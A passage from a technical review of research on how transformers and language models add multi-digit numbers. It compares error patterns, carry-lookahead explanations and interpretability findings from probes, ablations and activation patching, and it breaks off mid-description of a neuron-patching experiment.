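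The balanced data may also matter. Lee and colleagues' training set contains all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, which provide direct training on the ones column. In Zhao's data, a sum of four one-digit numbers occurs about once in 100 million examples. Products with a one-digit factor made a large difference to multiplication, and short sums could have a similar effect on addition. To test this, researchers could train models in both formats on two and four operands, with and without short sums.

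Other learning curves for two-operand addition differ on which digits are learned first. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) measured how closely a model's output followed the correct function for each digit. Early in training, the models learned the higher digits before the lower ones. For instance, a model trained on sums with at least one five-digit number started with the fifth and sixth digits from the right.

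*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), which used standard digit order, reports that the model learned the digits largely independently. The loss for the highest operand column started lower than for the middle columns and stayed lower. But once the model learned to predict the ones digit, that digit's loss quickly became the lowest. For the middle digits, the model improved at adding the two digits in a column before it improved at including the carry. It handled short carries such as 45 + 55 well but was unreliable on longer chains such as 445 + 555. The leading digit may thus have an early advantage with two operands as well, but the ones digit is not always learned much later.

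### From learning order to final method

Zhong concludes in his post that transformers are not rule learners unless they train on carefully designed reasoning data. The learning order supports this only for the period before the model has mastered the task. He reports that errors fall to almost zero with enough training, and by then the model may have replaced its early approximation with a more exact method.

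In the later version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested reversed models on unusual sums. For each number of operands, they chose models that solved more than 97% of ordinary test sums.

| Test sums | 2 operands | 3 operands | 4 operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Operands that differ only in the ones digit | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
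| Total within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The last row is the hardest test of carry chains with two operands. In most of these sums, such as 890 + 109 = 999, the tens and hundreds columns each add up to 9, so a carry from the ones would reach the leading digit. A model that could not compute whether such a carry arrives would get about half of them wrong, but the two-operand model got only 2% wrong.

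A model can therefore learn digits from the leading one down and still end up handling carries almost perfectly. It may add in columns, inferring the carries from the digits it has already written, or it may have refined an estimate of the total until it was nearly exact. Both methods have the most trouble close to a multiple of 1,000, where a difference of one changes every digit, so these scores fit either one. Neither the order in which a model writes digits nor the order in which it learns them is enough to identify its final method.

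## Wrong answers from models that write the leading digit first

A trained model's mistakes can show more about how it computes than its learning curves do. If the carry-burden reading is right, a model that writes the leading digit first should make mistakes mainly where the next column alone doesn't determine whether there is a carry. In the experiments below, many mistakes do occur near carries, but the models use more than the next column, and some of their largest errors come from adding the wrong digits.

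### The one-column rule on two operands

Baeumel and colleagues derived a numerical prediction from their one-column rule and tested it on 5,000 sums of two numbers between 100 and 899, with totals below 1,000. Three of their models write one digit per token, so they must write the hundreds digit first. The prompt contained either the sum alone or one solved example followed by the sum.

| First digit correct | Sum alone | After one solved example |
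|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The sum of two digits can take 19 values, from 0 to 18. The rule gives the correct carry for 18 of them and guesses at random when the sum is 9, so its predicted score is (18 + 0.5) / 19, or 97.4%.

This calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely, but random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, not 5%, so the rule should get about 95% of first digits right. A model can do slightly better by always guessing that there is no carry, since two random ones digits produce one only 45% of the time. Leaving out totals above 999 removes some more sums with a carry. Even so, no rule that sees only the hundreds and tens columns can score more than about 96% on sums drawn this way. (The corrected figures are this report's own arithmetic.)

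The correction matters most for Gemma-2-9B. Its score of 98.8% is only slightly above the published prediction but far above the corrected 96%. With 5,000 problems, chance would move the score by only a few tenths of a point, so the model must be using the ones column at least some of the time.

### Five kinds of carry

Baeumel and colleagues also wrote five sets of 100 sums that differ in how a carry reaches the hundreds digit. The table gives the share of first digits each model got right when the prompt contained only the sum.

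| Test set | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens undecided, carry from the ones | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens undecided, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

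Almost all the mistakes are in the last two rows, as both the one-column rule and the carry-burden reading predict. But the scores there are too high for the one-column rule. The tens digits add up to 9 in both rows, so a model that ignores the ones column would predict a carry equally often in each. If it predicted a carry 70% of the time, it would get 70% of the problems in the first row right and 30% in the second. Whatever the rate, the two scores should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 148% for Mistral-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B.

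Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add a carry when it is unclear whether one is needed, which would explain its 94%. But a model that did this and ignored the ones column would get only about 6% of the last set right, not 80%. All three models seem to use some information from the ones column, but not enough to determine the carry reliably.

The five sets do not account for every mistake. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B each score about three points lower on the random sums than expected from their results on these sets. Gemma-2-9B's score is within half a point of the expected value.

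The fourth model, Llama-3-8B, got the first digit right on every sum in the last two sets. It writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so it has to work out the carry from the ones column in one forward pass. A pretrained model can therefore work through a short carry chain without writing out intermediate steps. But it also reads each operand as a single token, so this result does not show that a model reading separate digits could do the same.

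### Why later digits are poor evidence

In these sets, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B get the whole answer right almost as often as they get the first digit right. When they make a mistake, it is nearly always in the first digit, and it then affects the digits they write next.

Baeumel and colleagues give two examples of how a model completes an answer after getting the leading digit wrong. On 246 + 155 = 401, a model that starts with 3 writes 391, not 301. On 256 + 142 = 398, a model that starts with 4 writes 400. They explain both answers as the model staying numerically close to the correct sum.

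Column addition explains the first example just as well, but not the second. In the first, the leading 3 implies that the tens column produced no carry, and 4 + 5 without a carry is 9. In the second, the leading 4 implies that the tens column did produce a carry, which would make the tens digit 0. The ones digits add up to 8, so column addition would give 408.

A single wrong carry produces two wrong digits in one case and three in the other. Counting wrong digits would make these look like different kinds of failure, although both began with the same kind of mistake. The digits after the first error are better evidence of how a model continues after a wrong digit than of how it adds. Lee and colleagues' test with random higher digits has the same problem.

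### From two operands to eleven

With more operands, carries can be larger, and more of them can't be determined from a single column. For k operands, the largest carry out of the ones column is m = ⌊9k/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the next column's digits sum to t, its carry is between ⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + m)/10⌋. The one-column rule picks one of these two values at random.

In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28 and m is 3, so the rule leaves a guess between a carry of 2 and 3. The ones digits add up to 21 and carry 2 into the tens, which brings that sum to 30, so the correct carry is 3. With four operands, the rule leaves the carry to a guess whenever the column sum ends in 7, 8 or 9.

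Baeumel and colleagues tested sums of up to 11 three-digit numbers and describe the rule as "a very precise upper bound" on how often the models get the first digit right. Looking only one column ahead does not by itself produce the steep decline in accuracy. Suppose that four tens digits add up to 27. The carry into the hundreds column rises from 2 to 3 only if the ones digits add up to 30 or more, which happens in about 2% of cases. A model that used only the tens column but had learned how large carries usually are would predict 2 and nearly always be right.

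The next table compares three calculations with the scores in Baeumel and colleagues' preprint, which tested the older Gemma-7B. The first column of percentages is their prediction. The next two are this report's calculations for random digits, the first using a coin flip and the second using the best possible guess.

| Operands | Published prediction | Coin flip | Best guess from one column | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
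|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 96% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 97% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 95% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 94% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 94% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| 11 | 55.0% | 55% | 92% | 5.4% | 12.2% |

The paper prints 54.0% in the last row, but its formula gives 55.0%. In the paper's notation, the two model columns refer to the hundreds digit, which is the first digit only when the total is below 1,000.

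A model limited to one column could keep its accuracy above 90% throughout. The models' actual accuracy falls far below that, so they must be guessing badly or making other mistakes. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that sums with eight or more operands were rare in the training data.

The models also make mistakes in the ones digit, which requires no lookahead because no carry enters its column. In the preprint's figures, Mistral-7B's accuracy on this digit drops from 95.4% with two operands to 78.9% with three and 64.0% with four. Some of these errors probably follow from earlier wrong digits. But with three operands, the ones digit was wrong in 21.1% of sums and the hundreds digit in only 12.2%, so the ones digit was wrong after a correct hundreds digit in at least 8.9% of sums. Adding three or four digits in one column seems to be hard for these models in itself.

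The agreement between the rule and the models is also weaker evidence for long lists of operands. Eleven random numbers between 100 and 899 always have a four-digit total, and a model that always began its answer with 5 would get that digit right about 49% of the time, close to the 55% that the rule predicts.

### A noisy estimate instead of a short view

A model might use all the lower columns but add them up imprecisely. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of explanation for Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. The researchers gave the model 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and compared its errors with a quantity they call the carry potential.

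The carry potential is the total of all the lower columns, measured in units of the current one. If r₁ is the digit sum of the next column, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. Wen and colleagues suppose that the model estimates Φ with a random error and then rounds down. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and σ the typical size of the error, the probability of a wrong carry is

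P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Mistakes should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two.

Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors follow this pattern, with peaks near 1 and 2 and low points in between. The best fit has σ ≈ 0.05 and accounts for 80% of the variance in the error rate.

The same formula plausibly explains the scores that the one-column rule could not produce. With σ = 0.05 and random digits, it predicts 68% accuracy on the two-operand sums where the ones carry into an undecided tens column, and 76% where they do not. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. Neither paper makes this comparison, and the closeness of the match is partly luck, since σ comes from another model and another task. But a noisy estimate can do much better than a coin flip on undecided columns without being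 reliable.

However, the fit does not rule out a model that looks only a short way ahead. With three operands, the one-column rule can't determine the carry when the next column adds up to 8, 9, 18 or 19. In these cases Φ is within about 0.2 of a whole number, so the rule's errors would also cluster near whole numbers, but less tightly. Wen and colleagues do not compare the two explanations on their data. With three operands, columns three or more places away add less than 0.03 to Φ, less than the estimated noise, so the error curve can't show whether the model uses them.

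If Wen and colleagues are right, errors that look like failed carries come from rounding an estimate of the answer's size. The model would then be using a different algorithm from one that carries, even though many of its mistakes occur where the carry-burden explanation predicts.

Chain length distinguishes only the one-column rule from the other possibilities. With two operands, one undecided column puts Φ within 0.1 of a whole number, and two put it within 0.01. At σ = 0.05, the error rate would rise from roughly a quarter or a third with one undecided column to between 42% and 50% with two or more. A model that runs out of layers would show a similar rise.

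### Sums of up to 100 digits

Longer sums give a model more chances to go wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, to add two numbers and write only the answer. They drew 100 random pairs for every length from 1 to 100 digits, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. They counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

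All the models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually computed the sum with a short program and made mistakes only when it did not use the program or copied the result wrongly.

Bie and colleagues sort most of the mistakes into two classes. In a close-carry error, either the first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, just short of a carry, or the digit is one too low and that column totals 10, just enough to carry. For example, any answer to 10 + 19 that starts with 3 is a close-carry error.

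In a misalignment error, the model adds digits that have different place values. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. A model that shifts the second number one place to the left adds 1234560 instead and gets 1790115. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match the sum for some shift of up to ten places. They estimate that a random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

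| Model | Mistakes in the two classes | Most common shift | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | – | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors. Across all the models, 9,347 answers contained only a close-carry error, 8,081 contained only a misalignment error, and 543 contained both. Some models also produced runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct one and sometimes thousands of digits long. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the shares of each error type may not hold for current systems.

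In misalignment errors, the model seems to pick the wrong digits and then add them correctly. Lack of lookahead can't explain these errors, because they don't depend on whether a carry is in doubt. Loose pattern matching doesn't explain them well either, because it wouldn't produce an answer whose first six digits match an exact sum of shifted numbers. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues saw similar mistakes in models trained on reversed digits, which suggests that misalignment has little to do with the order of the answer's digits.

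The close-carry errors look like better evidence for the carry-burden reading, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can work through a problem before they answer, and Bie and colleagues do not report how much the models did this. A model that has already worked out the sum in hidden text does not compute every carry in the forward pass that writes the first digit.

### Two ways to reach 10

Bie and colleagues include the incoming carry when they check whether a column totals 9 or 10. A total of 10 can therefore mean that the digits add up to 9 and receive a carry, or that they add up to 10 without one. Likewise, a total of 9 can mean 8 with a carry or 9 without one. The table shows these four cases for the hundreds digit of a sum. The shares are this report's own calculations for columns in the middle of a long random sum, where a carry arrives about half the time.

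| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the ones | Total | Example | Share of columns | Can the tens digits alone settle the carry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 248 + 145 = 393 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 241 + 152 = 393 | 5% | No |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 246 + 157 = 403 | 5% | No |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 241 + 162 = 403 | 4.5% | Yes |

Only the two middle rows need lookahead, so almost half of the places where a close-carry error is possible don't require it. The published error counts do not separate these places from the rest.

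Separating them would help to decide between the two explanations, for the same reason that sums such as 349 + 249 would. The sums 246 + 157 and 241 + 162, which both equal 403, make a closer comparison. A model that reads columns with too little lookahead should sometimes write 3 first in the first sum but not in the second. A model that estimates sizes should fail equally often on both, because 46 + 57 and 41 + 62 both equal 103. The same comparison works for the two sums that equal 393.

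If close-carry errors occurred only on undecided columns, that would support the carry-burden reading but not rule out the one-column rule. If they were equally common in all four rows, the models would probably be rounding an estimate, as Wen and colleagues propose. Bie and colleagues could take a first look by regrouping the answers they already have.

Baeumel and colleagues' five sets come close to this test but are too small. The carry-from-the-tens set includes sums whose tens digits add up to exactly 10, but with random digits only about 20 in 100 would do so. A noisy estimate with σ = 0.05 would cause about three mistakes in the whole set. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B made none and Gemma-2-2B made one, which slightly favours column reading but could easily be chance.

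### Are the carry mistakes independent?

Bie and colleagues also asked whether one close-carry error makes another more likely. In their simplest model, an AI system gets every other column right and fails at each close carry with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of solving a sum with n close carries is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a probability p of getting each close carry wrong, it solves 86% of sums with 15 close carries when p is 1%, but only 46% when p is 5%. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15. Critics of autoregressive models similarly argue that errors accumulate, but they count the chance of error per token rather than per close carry.

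To test the idea, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and kept those that a model either solved or got wrong because of a close-carry error. They chose p to match the overall error rate. This guarantees that the formula gives the right accuracy on these sums, so only the position of the first error tests the idea. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly i correct close carries before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ.

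The prediction was often nearly right, and was most accurate for Gemma 3 27B. It failed most clearly at the end of the answer, where several models made fewer mistakes at the last close carry than predicted. Bie and colleagues link this to a general rise in accuracy on the lowest digits.

Shorter carry chains may be part of the reason. An undecided column always totals 9 or 10, so it is always a close carry. No undecided columns can lie to the right of the last close carry, so looking two columns ahead is always enough to settle that carry. Earlier close carries can start longer chains.

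A coin flip, a noisy estimate and a model with too little lookahead could all pass the test for independence, so passing it does not help to choose between these explanations. Suppose a model fails only on undecided columns and never on digits that add up to 8 or 10. The two kinds of close carry are mixed at random through a long sum, so the position of the first error would still follow nearly the same curve, with p as the average of the two failure rates.

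### Errors that follow the tokens

GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three digits than on numbers one or two digits longer. The difficulty of the carries does not follow this pattern, because the expected number of undecided columns grows steadily with length.

The tokenizer divides a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining one or two digits in a shorter token at the end. A 30-digit number fills ten complete tokens, but a 31-digit number ends with a single-digit token. Bie and colleagues found the same three-digit period in the misalignment errors of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all seem to group digits this way. They did not find it in models that use a separate token for each digit. Those models still tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so the mixture of long and short tokens may be what causes trouble.

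Singh and Strouse had seen a more extreme case in 2023 models. In *Tokenization counts*, they asked GPT-3.5 to add numbers with seven to nine digits. In its best setting, with eight solved examples in the prompt, it answered 75.6% of the problems correctly in the usual format and 97.8% when commas grouped the digits from the right. Other separators worked about as well as commas. Extra tokens that did not change the grouping gave no such improvement, so the gain did not come from additional computation.

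Almost all of the difference came from sums whose answer was longer than either operand, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. GPT-3.5 divides the operands into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 but the answer into 118|315|36, so the answer's groups don't line up with the operands'. It solved only 8.25% of these sums. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong, often by much more than one.

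Computing carries too late cannot explain this pattern, because GPT-3.5 got the first token right. That token needs the most lookahead, and the answer's leading 1 is itself a carry. Singh and Strouse take the regularity of the errors as a sign that the model follows some systematic procedure rather than loosely matching similar sums.

They also found no relation between accuracy and the number of carries in a sum. This seems to be only weak evidence against the carry-burden reading, because the number of carries is a poor measure of how far ahead a model must look. In 666 + 777, every column produces a carry, but a model can tell this from each column's own digits. In 445 + 554 = 999, there are no carries, but the tens and ones columns each add up to 9, so a model has to check both before it can write the first digit.

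The few remaining errors fit the carry-burden reading better. When commas grouped the digits from the right, GPT-3.5 missed 25 of 1,300 sums, and 24 of these answers were off by one, always in the last digit of a token. The model produces the three digits of a token together, so it can work out the carries between them in the same pass. But the carry into the last digit comes from the next token, which the model has not written yet. *Tokenization counts* presents this pattern only as preliminary evidence that off-by-one errors are more likely across token boundaries, and the sample is small.

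Baeumel and colleagues tested the same boundary on purpose. They gave Llama-3 sums of two six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens of three digits each. The thousands digit is then the last digit of the first token. For the 70-billion-parameter version they report these accuracies:

| Test set | Example | Leading digit | Thousands digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 111234 + 111514 | 70% | 79% |
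| Carry from the hundreds | 111721 + 111435 | 66% | 67% |
| Hundreds undecided, carry from the tens | 111382 + 111634 | 65% | 48% |

Accuracy drops to 48% where the one-column rule predicts a drop, and the 8-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern. But no test set has sums in which the hundreds digits alone don't settle whether to carry and no carry comes from the tens, so the results can't show whether the model guesses at random or tends to leave out the carry. The rule also predicts that a carry produced by the hundreds digits themselves should be easy, yet accuracy on the thousands digit fell by 12 points in those sums. Even in sums with no carries, 30% of the leading digits were wrong, so a large part of this model's errors must have another cause.

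## Circuits and probes in models that write the leading digit first

Models that fail to work out a carry before writing the digit it affects get many of the same sums wrong as models that estimate the size of the answer. Researchers can't distinguish the two by their errors alone, so they have looked at the computation inside the models. Small models trained only on arithmetic can learn to resolve carries almost without error while writing the leading digit first, if they have at least two layers. The evidence for large language models is less complete, and much of it comes from models that write the whole answer as a single token.

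### Probes, ablations and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as a carry, from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

An ablation removes one component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the answers get worse, the model depended on that component. If they stay the same, the component may be useless, or another component may do the same job.

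Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a researcher copies one component's activations from a run on 147 + 255 (= 402) into a run on 147 + 252 (= 399), and the leading digit changes from 3 to 4. That component must transmit information that determines whether the tens column carries into the hundreds. The information could be the result of checking the columns, or a rough estimate of the sum of the last two digits of each number, since 47 + 55 is more than 100 and 47 + 52 is less.

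### One layer looks two columns ahead

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez analysed a one-layer model with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. They divide the task into five subtasks:

- Base Add: add the two digits in a column and keep the last digit of the result.
- Make Carry 1: check whether the two digits add up to 10 or more.
- Make Sum 9: check whether they add up to exactly 9.
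- Use Carry 1: add the carry from the next lower column.
- Use Sum 9: pass a carry on through a column that adds up to 9.

Each head reads a different column. To write the hundreds digit, for example, one head adds the hundreds digits, another determines whether the tens digits carry, add up to 9 or do neither, and a third checks whether the ones digits carry. The feed-forward network then has to map each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to an answer digit. Quirke and Barez say they have not confirmed this last step by experiment.

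Ablations support the division of labour between the heads. On sums without carries, removing the head that adds the current column raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Overwriting the model's activations at every position before the equals sign had no effect, and the model computes each answer digit at the position just before it writes that digit.

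This method looks two columns ahead, which explains why the model can solve 45 + 55 but not 445 + 555. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) reproduced the one-layer model in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* and counted 12,621 wrong answers in a million, or about 1.3%. In one example they give, the model answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

The error rate is close to that of a two-column rule. A model that looked two columns ahead and otherwise assumed no carry would get 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. The example fits this rule less well. In 555 + 446, the tens add up to 9 and the ones carry, so a two-column rule would get the hundreds digit right and answer 0001. A model that never checked for sums of 9, as the later paper describes the one-layer model, would write 0901, but it would get about 17% of random sums wrong. Both rates are calculated for random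 sums, so they apply to the reported count only if the test sums were random. The accuracy therefore fits the original account better than the later summary of it.

Increasing the share of long carry chains in the training data made the one-layer model learn faster but did not lower its final loss, so a shortage of examples was not the main problem. Adding a fourth or fifth head did not help either. The smallest model with a much lower loss had two layers of three heads each. This is good evidence for the carry-burden reading in small models, since the errors on long chains went away when the model had more steps to resolve the carries.

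### Exact addition from the left

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models, nearly all with two or three layers. Sixteen only add, seven only subtract, and 23 do both. The numbers have between 5 and 15 digits, with one token per digit. For 60% of the training data, they produced rare cases, for example by changing digits of one operand so that randomly chosen columns added up to 9.

Twenty-nine of the models got fewer than ten answers in a million wrong, including addition models for numbers of up to 13 digits. The 13-digit model made one mistake in a million sums. If the test sums were random, a model that could look only five columns ahead would make about 36 mistakes, so this one must follow longer carry chains. The paper also reports that models solved 555555555 + 444444448 = 1000000003, where the carry passes through eight undecided columns.

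Quirke and colleagues derived an algorithm that works from left to right from the internals of the accurate models. It gives each column one of three states (sends a carry, sends none, or undecided) and combines neighbouring states using the same rule as carry-lookahead adders. The table shows the steps of their five-digit version on 54628 + 45375 = 100003, a sum with the longest possible carry chain.

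| Latest token in the text | What the algorithm works out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, hundreds digit of the second operand | State of the hundreds: 6 + 3 = 9 | Undecided |
| 7, tens digit | State of the tens: 2 + 7 = 9 | Undecided |
| 5, ones digit | The ones carry (8 + 5 = 13), and the tens pass it on | Carry into the hundreds |
| = | The hundreds, thousands and ten-thousands all pass the carry on | Write 1 |
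| 1 | Ten-thousands: 5 + 4, plus the carry | Write 0 |
| 0 | Thousands: 4 + 5, plus the carry | Write 0 |
| 0 | Hundreds: 6 + 3, plus the carry | Write 0 |
| 0 | Tens: 2 + 7, plus the carry | Write 0 |
| 0 | Ones: 8 + 5, without a carry | Write 3 |

The algorithm starts before the question is complete, because the model makes a forward pass at every token of the prompt and can compare the second operand's digits with the first's as it reads them. The one-layer model did not do this. In the two-layer models, a single component at the second operand's tokens often affects several answer digits. For instance, one attention head at the last operand digit helps with four of the six answer digits.

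Quirke and colleagues also found that when one five-digit model writes the hundreds digit, it checks the tens digits again instead of reusing the carry it has already computed. It uses the earlier carry only when the two results differ. They suggest that the model learned this simpler check first, which gave about 90% accuracy, and later learned to correct it.

The algorithm is exact, and a Python version of it made no mistakes in a million additions. But matching a model's answers does not show that the model uses this algorithm, because any two exact methods give the same answers.

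### Does the network really work this way?

To compare the algorithm with the models, Quirke and colleagues searched each network for components that could perform its subtasks. A suitable component had to attend to the right digits, act early enough for later steps to use its result, and affect the expected answers when ablated. They found every required part in a valid place in all 27 accurate models that add, including those that also subtract. The heads that performed each subtask varied from model to model.

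This search covers only parts that the algorithm requires, so it can show that they are present but not that the model relies on nothing else. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment on a five-digit model, in which they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the output of the rest.

| Components kept | Others replaced by their averages | Others replaced by values from other sums |
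|---|---|---|
| The 48 that the search identified | 94% of the original accuracy | 62% |
| 48 chosen at random | 0% | 0% |

The identified components clearly perform most of the computation. The random sets are easy to beat, though, because a random selection would almost certainly leave out a component that every sum needs. If the test used ordinary sums, it also provides little evidence about long carry chains, because a five-digit model that could look only two columns ahead would still get more than 98% of those sums right.

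The patching experiments test carries more directly. In two addition models and two that also subtract, Quirke and colleagues swapped activations between sums that differed in a carry affecting one answer digit. The swap changed only that digit, and swaps between sums with the same carry did not change it. When they moved the final carry signal gradually from "no carry" to "carry", the output jumped from one digit to the next instead of changing gradually. They found the same jump in addition models of five sizes, from 5 to 13 digits.

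No single component was necessary for delivering the carry, because several heads transmit the same signal. This redundancy also makes ablation misleading. In a six-digit model that adds and subtracts, the search missed a group of three heads that deliver the borrow in subtraction. Patching all three changed the answer digit every time, but patching any one alone had almost no effect.

The algorithm resolves every carry by the time the model reaches the equals sign, but probes of the network detect the resolved carry later, at the positions where the model is about to write an answer digit. The delay is two tokens in the five- and six-digit models and three in the eight-digit ones. The five-digit pseudocode also has a first-layer attention head combine several columns, although a head in that layer can read only the tokens, not what the model has computed at other positions. The pseudocode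 therefore describes the logic of the computation more accurately than how the network implements it.

It is therefore still uncertain how two layers can resolve a chain of many columns. They can't do this by merging one pair of states per layer. The model may give each column +1 if it sends a carry, −1 if it sends none and 0 if it is undecided, then add these values with weights that double from each column to the next one on its left. The sign of the total would then give the carry, because the leftmost decided column outweighs all the columns to its right combined. This is a conjecture, not a result from the paper, but it would explain the three states, the sudden jump, and why the signals for "carry" and "no carry" lie closer together in models for longer numbers. Quirke and colleagues say that this last finding is consistent with a place-value code.

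They are open about the limits of their evidence:

- They made the detailed causal tests on only four models. For the others, they rely on the automated search.
- They show that the carry reaches the answer and changes it, but not that any single head selects the column that decides it.
- In the largest models, their probes can't clearly locate the source of the carry.
- The test with 48 components used one training run per model.
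- The models have about 10 million parameters, and the paper makes no claim that large language models work the same way.

Despite these gaps, the models show that a transformer can add exactly while writing the leading digit first. They classify the columns and resolve the carries in time for the leading digit, rather than passing a carry from column to column as the school method does. Their algorithm therefore differs from the one people use, but it still performs exact addition with carries.

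### Where the carry is added

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied which layer performs each part of addition. His main models have two layers and add three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. They are encoder-only, so they produce all the answer digits at once and digit order plays no role. He also trained a decoder-only model, which writes the digits one at a time from the left.

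In both kinds of model, the first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, treating a sum of 9 as a special case. Attention in the second layer brings in information from the next lower column and determines whether there is a carry. The final feed-forward network then adds the carry.

The table shows how often the hundreds digit was right after Kruthoff removed one of these parts. He averaged the encoder-only results over six training runs.

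| Sums | Encoder-only, without the head that decides on carries | Encoder-only, without the final feed-forward network | Decoder-only, without the final feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No column carries | 52% | 90% | 99% |
| Only the tens carry | 100% | 14% | 30% |
| Tens add up to 9, and the ones carry | 100% | 12% | 25% |

All the wrong hundreds digits in the table were off by one. Without the deciding head, the models added unneeded carries, while they usually omitted needed ones without the final network. The decoder-only model also added a carry to every sum when it lost its deciding head. Deciding on a carry and adding it are therefore separate steps, at least for numbers this short.

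In Kruthoff's one-layer models, by contrast, the activations for different sums never group by whether a digit needs a carry, and the models don't reach perfect accuracy. This is consistent with the finding that one layer was not enough for five-digit sums.

The two-layer procedure is less general than a true addition algorithm would be. When Kruthoff trained an encoder-only model on three-digit sums and tested it on six-digit ones, it got only 10% to 15% right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training set made it nearly perfect. He found that the parts for carrying were in place halfway through the original training, but the model later lost the ability to use them on longer numbers.

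Kruthoff then looked for the same pattern in three 7-billion-parameter language models, using 1,000 four-digit sums. In each model, he found a pair of attention heads that is very important for addition.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 33% | 17% |
| Llemma | 87% | 30% |
| Zephyr | 85% | 34% |

In Llemma, a model trained on mathematical text, the activations first separate columns by whether their digits sum to at least 10, and in later layers they separate digits by whether they need a carry. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive. Any successful adder might sort digits by carry, and he did not patch these models to see whether they use the distinction.

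### Language models that write digit by digit

A language model limited to one column of lookahead should not use the ones digits when it writes the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer. Baeumel and colleagues looked for signs of this limit in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2. They trained separate linear probes for each layer to read all three answer digits from the model's activations just before it writes the hundreds digit. They used 4,500 sums for training and 500 for testing.

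The probes read the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well. They did notably worse on the ones digit, with accuracy below 24% in every layer. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models do not account for any effect the ones column might have on the hundreds digit.

The probe results don't fully support that conclusion. To write the hundreds digit, a model needs the carry from the ones column but not the ones digit of the answer. If its activations encoded only that carry about the ones column, a probe's best guess for the ones digit would be 0 when there is a carry and 9 when there isn't. These guesses would be right 19% of the time on random digits. Accuracy below 24% is therefore compatible with activations that encode the carry perfectly or not at all. Probing for the carry itself would be a better test. The models' accuracy on the sets with undecided tens columns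 already suggests that they make some use of the ones column.

Baeumel and colleagues also intervened in Gemma-2-9B. Their earlier work had identified separate groups of neurons for the hundreds and tens digits, but none for the ones digit. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit, they patched the tens neurons in layers 28 to 31. In their example, the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578, and the patched-in activations come from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens digits produce a carry.

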